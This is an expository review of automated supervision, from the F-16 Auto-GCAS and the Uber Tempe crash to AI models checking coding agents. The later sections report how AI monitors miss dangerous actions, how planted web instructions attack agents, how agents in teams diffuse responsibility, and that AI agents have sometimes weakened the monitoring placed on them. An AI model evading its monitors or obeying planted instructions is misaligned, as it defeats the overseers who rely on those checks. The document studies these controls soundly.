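In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots with extensive experience of Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it had been shown to avoid false alarms, which fits the experiments on alarms and compliance. They also valued its reliability in tests and its recovery manoeuvre, which resembled the one pilots learn in training.

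The pilots liked being able to see an intervention coming. Two arrow-shaped marks on the head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery. A pilot can't check the decision once the system acts, but can learn over many flights whether the marks meet when they should. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might also use the marks to fly closer to the ground. A pilot who believes the system will always save them may fly more aggressively and offset the safety it was meant to add.

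These interviews explain why test pilots came to accept the system, but they can't measure how much each feature contributed. The test pilots were also unusual users because they had watched the system work under controlled conditions. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) examined acceptance and trust among Air Force F-16 pilots.

The developers and the pilots broadly agreed on how much authority the system should have. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers to choose the highest level they would accept on the ten-level scale of automation. Eighty per cent chose level 7, at which the computer acts and then tells the person what it did. In a related study, 65 per cent of pilots chose the same level.

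*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Both counts are undated, and the higher one is presumably more recent.

Some of these cases are hard to dispute because the pilot was unconscious and could not have responded to a warning. Popular Science describes two such F-16 pilots, who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart. Cases in which the pilot was conscious are less certain, because the pilot might have recovered unaided.

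A count of saves also leaves out needless recoveries. Lyons and colleagues report that pilots cared greatly about avoiding them, but do not report how often they happened. The often-quoted figure of 98 per cent is the share of past crashes that the designers meant the system to prevent, so it is weaker evidence than the saves.

Nevertheless, the F-35 received the system in 2019, and Israel will soon install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

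### Adaptive automation

Auto-GCAS takes control for a few seconds. Adaptive automation shifts tasks between a person and a machine as conditions change, and a shift may last for the rest of a mission. The layer that decides when to shift a task may monitor particular events, the person's performance or physical signs of strain, so it often supervises the operator as well as, or instead of, another machine.

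In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) tested automation that responded to the user's performance. Volunteers identified targets from a drone, directed a ground vehicle, answered messages and pressed a key whenever an icon on a map moved. In a first experiment, 16 people noticed 13 per cent of the movements that coincided with a flashing signal from the ground vehicle and 35 per cent of the others. This made the map task a useful test of whether people were keeping up.

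In the main experiment, another 16 people each completed 12 five-minute missions. In some missions, they worked without help. In others, software took over target identification halfway through, regardless of how well they were doing. In the adaptive missions, it took over at the same point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the icon movements so far.

| | No automation | Automation for everyone | Automation only after poor performance |
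|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed after the halfway point | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Awareness questions answered correctly after the halfway point | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both kinds of automation helped on all three measures. The adaptive kind did significantly better than the fixed kind on icon movements and workload, but not on the awareness questions. Parasuraman and colleagues think it did better because it responds to the individual and helps people when they need it.

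This is hard to accept because the adaptive software took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so people nearly always received the same help at the same moment as in the fixed condition. Even if detection in the other four missions had risen from zero to 100 per cent, the average would have risen by only about six points, and the difference was 15. Something else must explain most of the gap, perhaps chance or the way people responded to the two conditions. The experiment supports giving busy operators help with target identification, but it provides little evidence about the value of deciding who gets that help, and it didn't measure trust.

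Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies published between 2000 and 2025 that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. The average effects, in standard deviations, all favoured adaptive automation:

- **Workload:** 0.50 lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.75.
- **Trust:** 0.40 higher, with a wider interval that Johnson doesn't specify.
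- **Task performance:** 0.35 higher, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.60.
- **Safety measures,** such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures: 0.30 higher, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.55.

These averages mix two comparisons. An adaptive system may beat manual work because it includes automation, as the fixed system did in the drone experiment. The analysis also includes systems in which people, rather than software, decide when to switch.

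Johnson concludes that switching works best when the system explains why it is switching and lets people override it quickly. Switching in response to poor performance can damage trust if it is unexplained or badly timed, and some operators worried about "being taken over" when they performed poorly. But Johnson gives no statistics for these conclusions and doesn't list the 35 studies, so the conclusions are better treated as plausible design advice than as measured effects.

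A switch can also go wrong when the machine gives a task back. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) describes a test drive near Tokyo in a car with automated lane keeping. Inagaki was gripping the wheel tightly, and the car's computer classified him as not driving actively, based on the steering forces. It announced that it would return the steering to him, but he didn't catch the message. At the next gentle curve, the car went straight across the lane boundary. The computer could have required him to confirm that he understood and accepted the change before it returned the steering.

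### The dispute over final authority

Aviation has long had a principle that people must keep final authority over automation. Inagaki (2010) explains in *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations* that people bear ultimate responsibility for safety, so they must be in command, and to command they must be involved and informed. The automation must also be predictable enough for them to monitor. International road traffic law similarly requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

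One reason for the principle is that a machine may misread the situation. Another is that it is unfair to blame a driver for an action the driver could not prevent. Regulators also worry that drivers will stop paying attention if a car handles every emergency. Inagaki reported in 2011 that this concern led to emergency braking in Japan that was designed to reduce the damage from a collision but not to prevent it.

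Inagaki points out that a warning leaves the decision with a driver who may be unable to make it. Many drivers in collisions neither brake nor steer before impact, perhaps because they are looking away or have panicked. Inagaki argues that if the machine can detect that the driver has not taken a necessary action, it should sometimes be allowed to take that action without asking.

Blocking a driver's action is more controversial. A car might detect a fast vehicle approaching from behind and stop the driver from changing lanes, but the driver may have a reason the car's sensors can't detect, such as an obstacle ahead. Inagaki distinguishes hard protection, which the driver can't override, from soft protection, which the driver can. Drivers sometimes prefer soft protection, although it is less certain to prevent the error.

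A simulation by Inagaki and colleagues shows how waiting for the driver to respond can lead to collisions. Two cars are travelling at 100 kilometres per hour, the second under cruise control, when the first brakes hard. The computer in the second car can only alert the driver, alert the driver and brake if there is no response after two seconds, or alert the driver and brake at once. The table shows collisions in 5,000 runs of one scenario, in which drivers became less attentive after ten uneventful encounters in a row.

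| | Cars 80 metres apart | Cars 50 metres apart |
|---|---|---|
| Alert only | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alert, then brake after two seconds | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alert and brake at once | 0 | 0 |

At 80 metres, the computer can wait two seconds for the driver to act, but at 50 metres the same wait removes most of the benefit. The case for letting the computer take control therefore depends on how much time is left, and if it must always wait for the driver, it will sometimes act too late to stop the car.

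However, the simulation assumes that the computer always recognises an emergency and never brakes without one, and that drivers are equally prone to lose attention whichever system they have. If drivers relaxed faster because they expected the car to save them, the result could reverse. With a 50-metre gap, alerts alone led to 19 collisions when drivers took 20 uneventful encounters to relax, while delayed braking led to 1,280 when they took ten, and immediate braking still led to none.

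Inagaki doubts that people will rely too much on a system that acts only in emergencies, because they rarely see it work and the few seconds it saves are too short to use for anything else. This argument overlooks what people can gain before the emergency. A driver who expects the car to brake can look at a phone for the whole trip, and a pilot who expects a rescue can fly lower for the whole exercise.

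Auto-GCAS shows that the two positions can partly coexist. The system determines when to pull up, but the pilot chooses whether to have it on and, according to Defence Blog, can also override it. However, a disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is level and use an easy override to stop a correct recovery. Johnson's advice about quick overrides may therefore suit a gradual shift of tasks better than a last-second rescue.

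Responsibility remains hard to assign under either arrangement. Inagaki points out that the law often holds people responsible for failing to foresee and prevent harm, but complex automation makes harm harder to foresee. An operator can also keep formal authority over a machine without a realistic chance to use it.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

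The Volvo came with its own factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber had set to switch off whenever its self-driving system was on. According to the Board's report, Uber said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between commands if both systems tried to brake. Switching off Volvo's systems left Uber's software and the employee as the remaining safeguards.

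Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movements, which made it harder to predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits.

The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could have caused needless hard braking. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the employee time to take over. But the employee had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

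Auto-GCAS also waits to avoid needless interventions, but its designers set the wait by working backwards from the last moment at which a recovery would work, so it still intervenes in time. Uber's delay started when the software recognised a hazard and lasted one second however little time was left, which could make a timely intervention impossible.

Volvo later simulated how its factory system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that the disabled system could well have saved her life.

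The Board named the employee's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's weak assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of its test drivers and inadequate measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. A second person would not have guaranteed an independent check, but the change left a single human supervisor in a car without the factory automatic braking or a self-driving system free to brake hard as soon as it recognised a danger.

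After the crash, Uber changed its design so that Volvo's emergency braking stayed on during automated driving. If the two systems disagree, one option is to obey whichever commands the harder braking. The car then fails to brake only if both systems miss the hazard, but it brakes needlessly whenever either one raises a false alarm. Engineers would have to decide whether the extra protection is worth the extra risk of being hit from behind.

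The choice is harder when two supervisors command conflicting maneuvers. One might command a dive to avoid another aircraft while the other commands a climb to avoid the ground. The Air Force's developers have combined Auto-GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft, as Weber describes. The designers of a combined system still have to decide which danger comes first, long before a pilot is in the situation.

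## AI systems that check other AI systems

The designers of the F-16's automatic pull-up could define failure in advance as hitting the ground. Failure is harder to define for an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as writing software. Whether an agent was right to delete a file depends on what the user wanted, and no fixed threshold can test for that. Developers have therefore begun to use one AI model to check another's work.

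*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides such arrangements into a task layer, where an AI system does the work, and an oversight layer, where people monitor the work and intervene, sometimes with the help of technology. An AI checker belongs to the oversight layer. Most checkers that researchers have tested only monitor, but some commercial ones can also block an action.

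### What people miss without an AI checker

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people working alone oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six participants, most of them intermediate programmers, each completed six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. Automatic tests then passed or failed the result. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the tests. The tests acted as a simple automated supervisor, so each silent defect was a miss by that supervisor. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

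Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were about as confident when they succeeded, so their confidence was almost no help in predicting mistakes. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better predictors, averaging 4.1 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they caught it, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of that time would have gone into repairs.

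A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task straight after one with failed tests, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The first figure comes from 12 people and the second from six, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The catch rate also rose from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. This feedback may have made them check more, or they may have improved with practice.

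*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who regularly use coding agents. Some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. These developers wanted oversight to be efficient rather than perfect, which is reasonable for routine work, but they can miss defects that the tests don't catch.

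One remedy is to display the agent's work more clearly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code while its user follows a list of its steps. With the existing display, people often missed small but important errors. When they asked the agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

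The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it cut the time to find errors by 0.65 standard deviations but improved accuracy by only 0.18. When participants missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher than with the old display. Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence is worrying. During the research, people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, so a clear account of the process can evidently reassure people without helping them check the result.

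### How well AI checkers find faults

An AI checker can read a whole record of an agent's work, which few people would do. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether eight models could pick out the decisions in such material that a user would want to know about. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each:

- **SpecGAP** removes several requirements from the description of a software project. The checker has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers, such as how a program scores unanswered questions.
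- **SilentSwap** leaves the description alone and makes five changes to the code. Each contradicts the description but passes the existing tests, like the silent defects that the 36 programmers faced.
- **FeedbackTrace** uses real sessions with coding agents and stops just before the user objected to something. The checker has to identify the decision behind the objection, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up.

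Only FeedbackTrace has the checker review decisions that an agent made in real use. The researchers planted the problems in the other two parts, so the right answers there are more certain but the situations are less natural.

Each of the eight models worked once from the original material and once from a version that grouped related evidence. For example, a fixed program linked each action to the request before it and the response after it, so the model did not have to piece them together. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the models, where 1 is perfect.

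| What the checker had to do | Original material | Organised evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find the missing requirements (SpecGAP) | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| Locate the changed code (SilentSwap) | 0.17 to 0.51 | 0.23 to 0.61 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to (FeedbackTrace) | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |

Even the best models fell well short of a perfect score. Organising the evidence usually helped, but it sometimes helped a model find the relevant evidence without improving its understanding of what had changed. Two other AI models produced the table's scores, using answers that human reviewers had checked, so the exact figures depend partly on those two models' judgement.

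The models did worse on long records. Sun and colleagues compared the shortest and longest thirds of the FeedbackTrace sessions for three of the models. Working from the original material, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of the short sessions and 42 per cent of the long ones. Length may not be the only cause, because long sessions may also contain subtler decisions. Although an AI checker doesn't get tired, it can still do worse on long tasks, where people most need help.

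Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks. In all five, Codex told the user about a problem with the work only when it had the added review. In one task, for example, test data had leaked into training and made the results look better. Five chosen cases show that the method can work, but not how often it would. Codex was also reviewing its own work, so this was not a test of an independent supervisor.

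### How the worker's account shifts the checker's threshold

A checker often receives both an answer and the worker's account of how it reached it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured sensitivity and threshold separately, as signal detection theory does for alarms, and found a different problem from the missed errors that one might expect a confident account to cause.

Their checkers were five AI models, which accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations. A user might ask for a cheap French restaurant with good food and service, and the recommended restaurant either met every requirement or failed one. The checkers also had customer reviews, and when the restaurant failed a requirement, one of the reviews always revealed it. The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied only the account of the worker's steps. They analysed 4,551 judgements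 on 19 tasks. The table covers the half of the experiment in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

| The worker's account | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Detailed steps | 100% | 60% | 2.7 |
| Detailed steps and an extra claim of verification | 100% | 60% | 2.7 |

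The checkers caught almost every flawed recommendation in all four conditions, even when the worker's account of its steps falsely claimed that it had verified the unmet requirement. But as the account grew more detailed, they rejected more correct work. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so most of the difference came from a lower threshold for rejection. An AI checker's threshold can therefore move when somebody changes how the worker describes its steps, whereas engineers can set an ordinary alarm's threshold once and expect it to stay there.

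Half of the recommendations in the experiment were flawed. If only one in 100 were flawed and the checker rejected flawed and sound recommendations at the same rates as before, about 2.5 per cent of its rejections would be correct without an account and 1.7 per cent with a detailed one. People who had to review the rejected work would soon have reason to ignore the checker. Even when half of the recommendations are flawed, the researchers calculate that the detailed account is worth supplying only if a miss is about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

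In about 60 per cent of the false alarms, the checker's stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Naming the restaurant beside each review eliminated that reason and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even with the names supplied, false alarms still became more common in three of the five models as the account became more detailed. In Google's Gemma 3, one of the three, they rose from 5 to 30 per cent. Some of these checkers counted a requirement as unmet when no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

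The two Claude Opus models in the experiment changed much less than the other three. The worst affected model, Qwen3-Next, rejected 96 per cent of correct recommendations when the reviews lacked names, up from 58 per cent. Its average reported confidence was 94 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one, so asking how sure it was would not have helped to identify its errors.

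The experiment can't show whether an account could hide a fault that is hard to find, because the evidence of every fault was easy to see. It also gives only a rough measure of sensitivity, because detection was so close to 100 per cent. But it shows that accuracy on test cases is not enough to choose a checker. Chen, Zheng and colleagues recommend also measuring how often the checker rejects good work, and removing or shortening the worker's account if the checker proves susceptible.

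### Do people decide better with an AI checker?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured whether an AI fact-checker improved people's judgement of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. One AI was checking another's work, and a person could use the findings. Of the experiments on AI-assisted decisions described here, this one is closest to the full arrangement of operator, supervisor and supervised system, although the supervisor only monitored.

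The AI fact-checker alone judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. People working alone judged 75.1 per cent correctly, and the majority view of several people was correct for 80.6 per cent. The fact-checker also estimated its confidence by judging each sentence up to 50 times and counting how often it reached the same verdict. For the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or less, the majority view of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the fact-checker.

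Jain and colleagues therefore left the AI's verdict in place where it was confident and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. The gain in accuracy depends on two things:

gain = share of cases passed to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the AI's accuracy on them)

The 280 sentences were 14.6 per cent of the total, and people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on them than the AI. Overall accuracy therefore rose by about 1.6 points, from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. The method works only if the AI's confidence picks out cases to pass to people that they judge better than it does. If they do worse on those cases, accuracy falls.

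The researchers also tried nine ways of showing people the fact-checker's findings, with about 70 participants in each group. The table shows the effect of several of these methods on the 280 hard sentences, compared with no help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear effect (64.0% against 61.5%) |
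| The verdict alone | More accurate | No significant effect |
| The verdict and the AI's confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and the verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Opposing arguments for each verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect |

People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict with reasoning or a confidence figure. Whenever the AI was wrong, they did worse than they would have done alone. The quotations helped without causing this over-reliance. Readers still have to decide what a quotation proves, and a good quotation can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it.

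Dividing the cases by confidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3 per cent when people had the search results and quotations. But some of the improvement over 89.3 per cent may be due to practice, because the researchers collected these judgements later and let earlier participants return. In a still later round, people without help had become much better at the task, and 82.7 per cent of their individual judgements were correct. In that round, the quotations gave no significant benefit, and showing people the verdict with reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. Help that suits beginners may therefore make them less accurate once they have experience.

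In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues looked for the same benefit in a wider set of questions and found very little. GPT-5 mini alone answered 68.9 per cent correctly and the human majority 49.9 per cent. The best way of dividing the questions between them reached 69.3 per cent, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions these were.

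In this study, the AI mostly answered questions or advised people rather than checking another AI's work. Some of the questions were about whether someone was being deceptive, and one set was about sabotage by AI agents. On these questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at predicting whether its answer was right, so it was not useful for deciding which cases a person should see. This is a serious weakness in a method that might have to detect AI systems that mislead their users.

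On questions where the AI had low confidence, Xu and colleagues also showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, about the same as the AI's own 37.7. It rose by 17 percentage points when the AI's answer was right and by five points, which was not statistically significant, when the answer was wrong. People seem to have improved mainly by adopting correct answers that the AI could have given without them.

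*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with older models in which help gave people no overall advantage. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language with GPT-3.5, which acted only as an adviser. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but the model alone scored 75 per cent. People who first read GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers did better than the others when its own answer was wrong, but not overall.

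In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of points to look up when checking its answer. Those with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. They knew the model was usually right and may have looked for evidence that it was right again.

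| Study | What the AI did | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Checked another AI's sentences | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3%, or 91.3% with quotations |
| Xu and colleagues | Mostly answered questions itself | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Advised people | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Answered, then suggested how to check its answer | Not comparable | 75% | 73%, or 74% without the suggestions |

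The tasks differ too much to compare the percentages between rows. But in the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues, people would have done slightly better by always accepting the AI's answer. That policy would provide no oversight, since nobody would catch the AI's errors, but its average score would not show this. Experiments on oversight should therefore report separately what people do when the AI is wrong.

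### When a second model approves an agent's actions

Coding agents can delete files, send data to other computers and change systems that customers depend on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before many such actions. In August 2026 the company began to replace these requests with auto mode for most individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, a second model decides whether each potentially harmful action may go ahead. This model is an automated supervisor with the power to override, though it can only block an action, not choose a better one.

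Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that allows or blocks a coding agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit code within the user's project without approval. For any other action, the model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the result is to block, the model examines the action again and reasons about it before deciding. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, control returns to the user.

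The second model is given the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve something. Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggest the same precaution for the opposite reason, because their checkers became too suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, the model missed more unauthorised actions when it was also given the agent's explanations and tool output. It missed the fewest when given only the actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

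The developer's own error rates show the effect of the second look.

| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses in 52 real actions that went too far | Misses in 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The extra reasoning seems to help the model tell safe actions from dangerous ones as well as raising the threshold, since a rough calculation from the first two columns gives a sensitivity of 2.9 for the filter and 3.6 for both stages. The miss rate of 17 per cent comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

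False alarms are less of a problem here than with an ordinary warning system. They go to the agent, which tries something else, so the user doesn't learn to ignore needless alerts. However, the user sees less of what the agent does, and the published tests did not measure whether people who use auto mode also check the finished work less.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the second model with human approval. The company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for coding tasks in a test environment. Once per session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually have run. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent.

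| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| The tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a command had needed approval from both auto mode and a tester, 110 would have been allowed instead of 116, so adding the tester would have made very little difference. If the two had made errors independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, in line with their overall refusal rate of 13.6 per cent. They refused only six, which suggests that the commands auto mode wrongly allowed also tended to mislead people.

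Fatigue seems to partly explain the testers' poor results. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after at least 50 requests. In everyday use, people approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate proves little by itself, but it fits the idea that people read a plan and just click through a long series of small requests.

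The experiment may exaggerate the gap, because the testers were working on an exercise, and a developer might look harder at a command that could destroy their own project. The company also sells the product, and it reports no false-alarm rate for this experiment. In real use, among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested was also less common in auto mode (2.4 per cent) than with manual approval (6.3 per cent). But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may do riskier work.

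An outside stress test, known here only through besthub.dev's summary, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, produced much less favourable results. Across 128 scenarios, many with deliberately ambiguous instructions, auto mode failed to stop 81 per cent of the dangerous actions and blocked 20 per cent of the safe ones. The summary's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the second model, because they were of a kind that needs no approval. A supervisor's miss rate therefore depends on which actions its designers send to it as well as on how well it judges them. A second-hand summary of one test deserves less weight than the original data would, but it shows how far the miss rate can vary with the choice of cases.

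Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned a test of both products against instructions that an attacker had planted in web pages and other material. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19 per cent of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 6 per cent when Auto-review was on. This drop is stronger evidence that a second model can prevent harm than the results for auto mode, because the three Claude models tested resisted almost every attack without it. Fewer than one in 1,000 attacks on them succeeded with auto mode off, and none succeeded with it on.

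Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer who leaves routine decisions to auto mode must still make the most important ones, but with less regular practice, one of the problems Bainbridge described in 1983.

### Responsibility in a team of agents

AI agents working together could check one another, but they can make less effort when they share the task, as people do when they share monitoring with a crewmate. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compared single agents with teams of the same Claude models on software and consulting tasks. The teams acted less safely, partly because of diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

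Letting the agents discuss the work in a group or criticise one another did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, and so did giving the whole team a written statement of the safety requirements. The results support giving one agent a clear duty to supervise instead of assuming that several capable agents will do so unprompted. But they don't show that a safety lead is an independent check. If it is the same model as its teammates, it may overlook the same faults, and tests have not yet shown whether the remedy works with other companies' models.

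An AI supervisor also needs protection from the system it supervises, because AI agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring placed on them. Monitors can depend less on what an agent writes or does by examining the activity inside the model. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.
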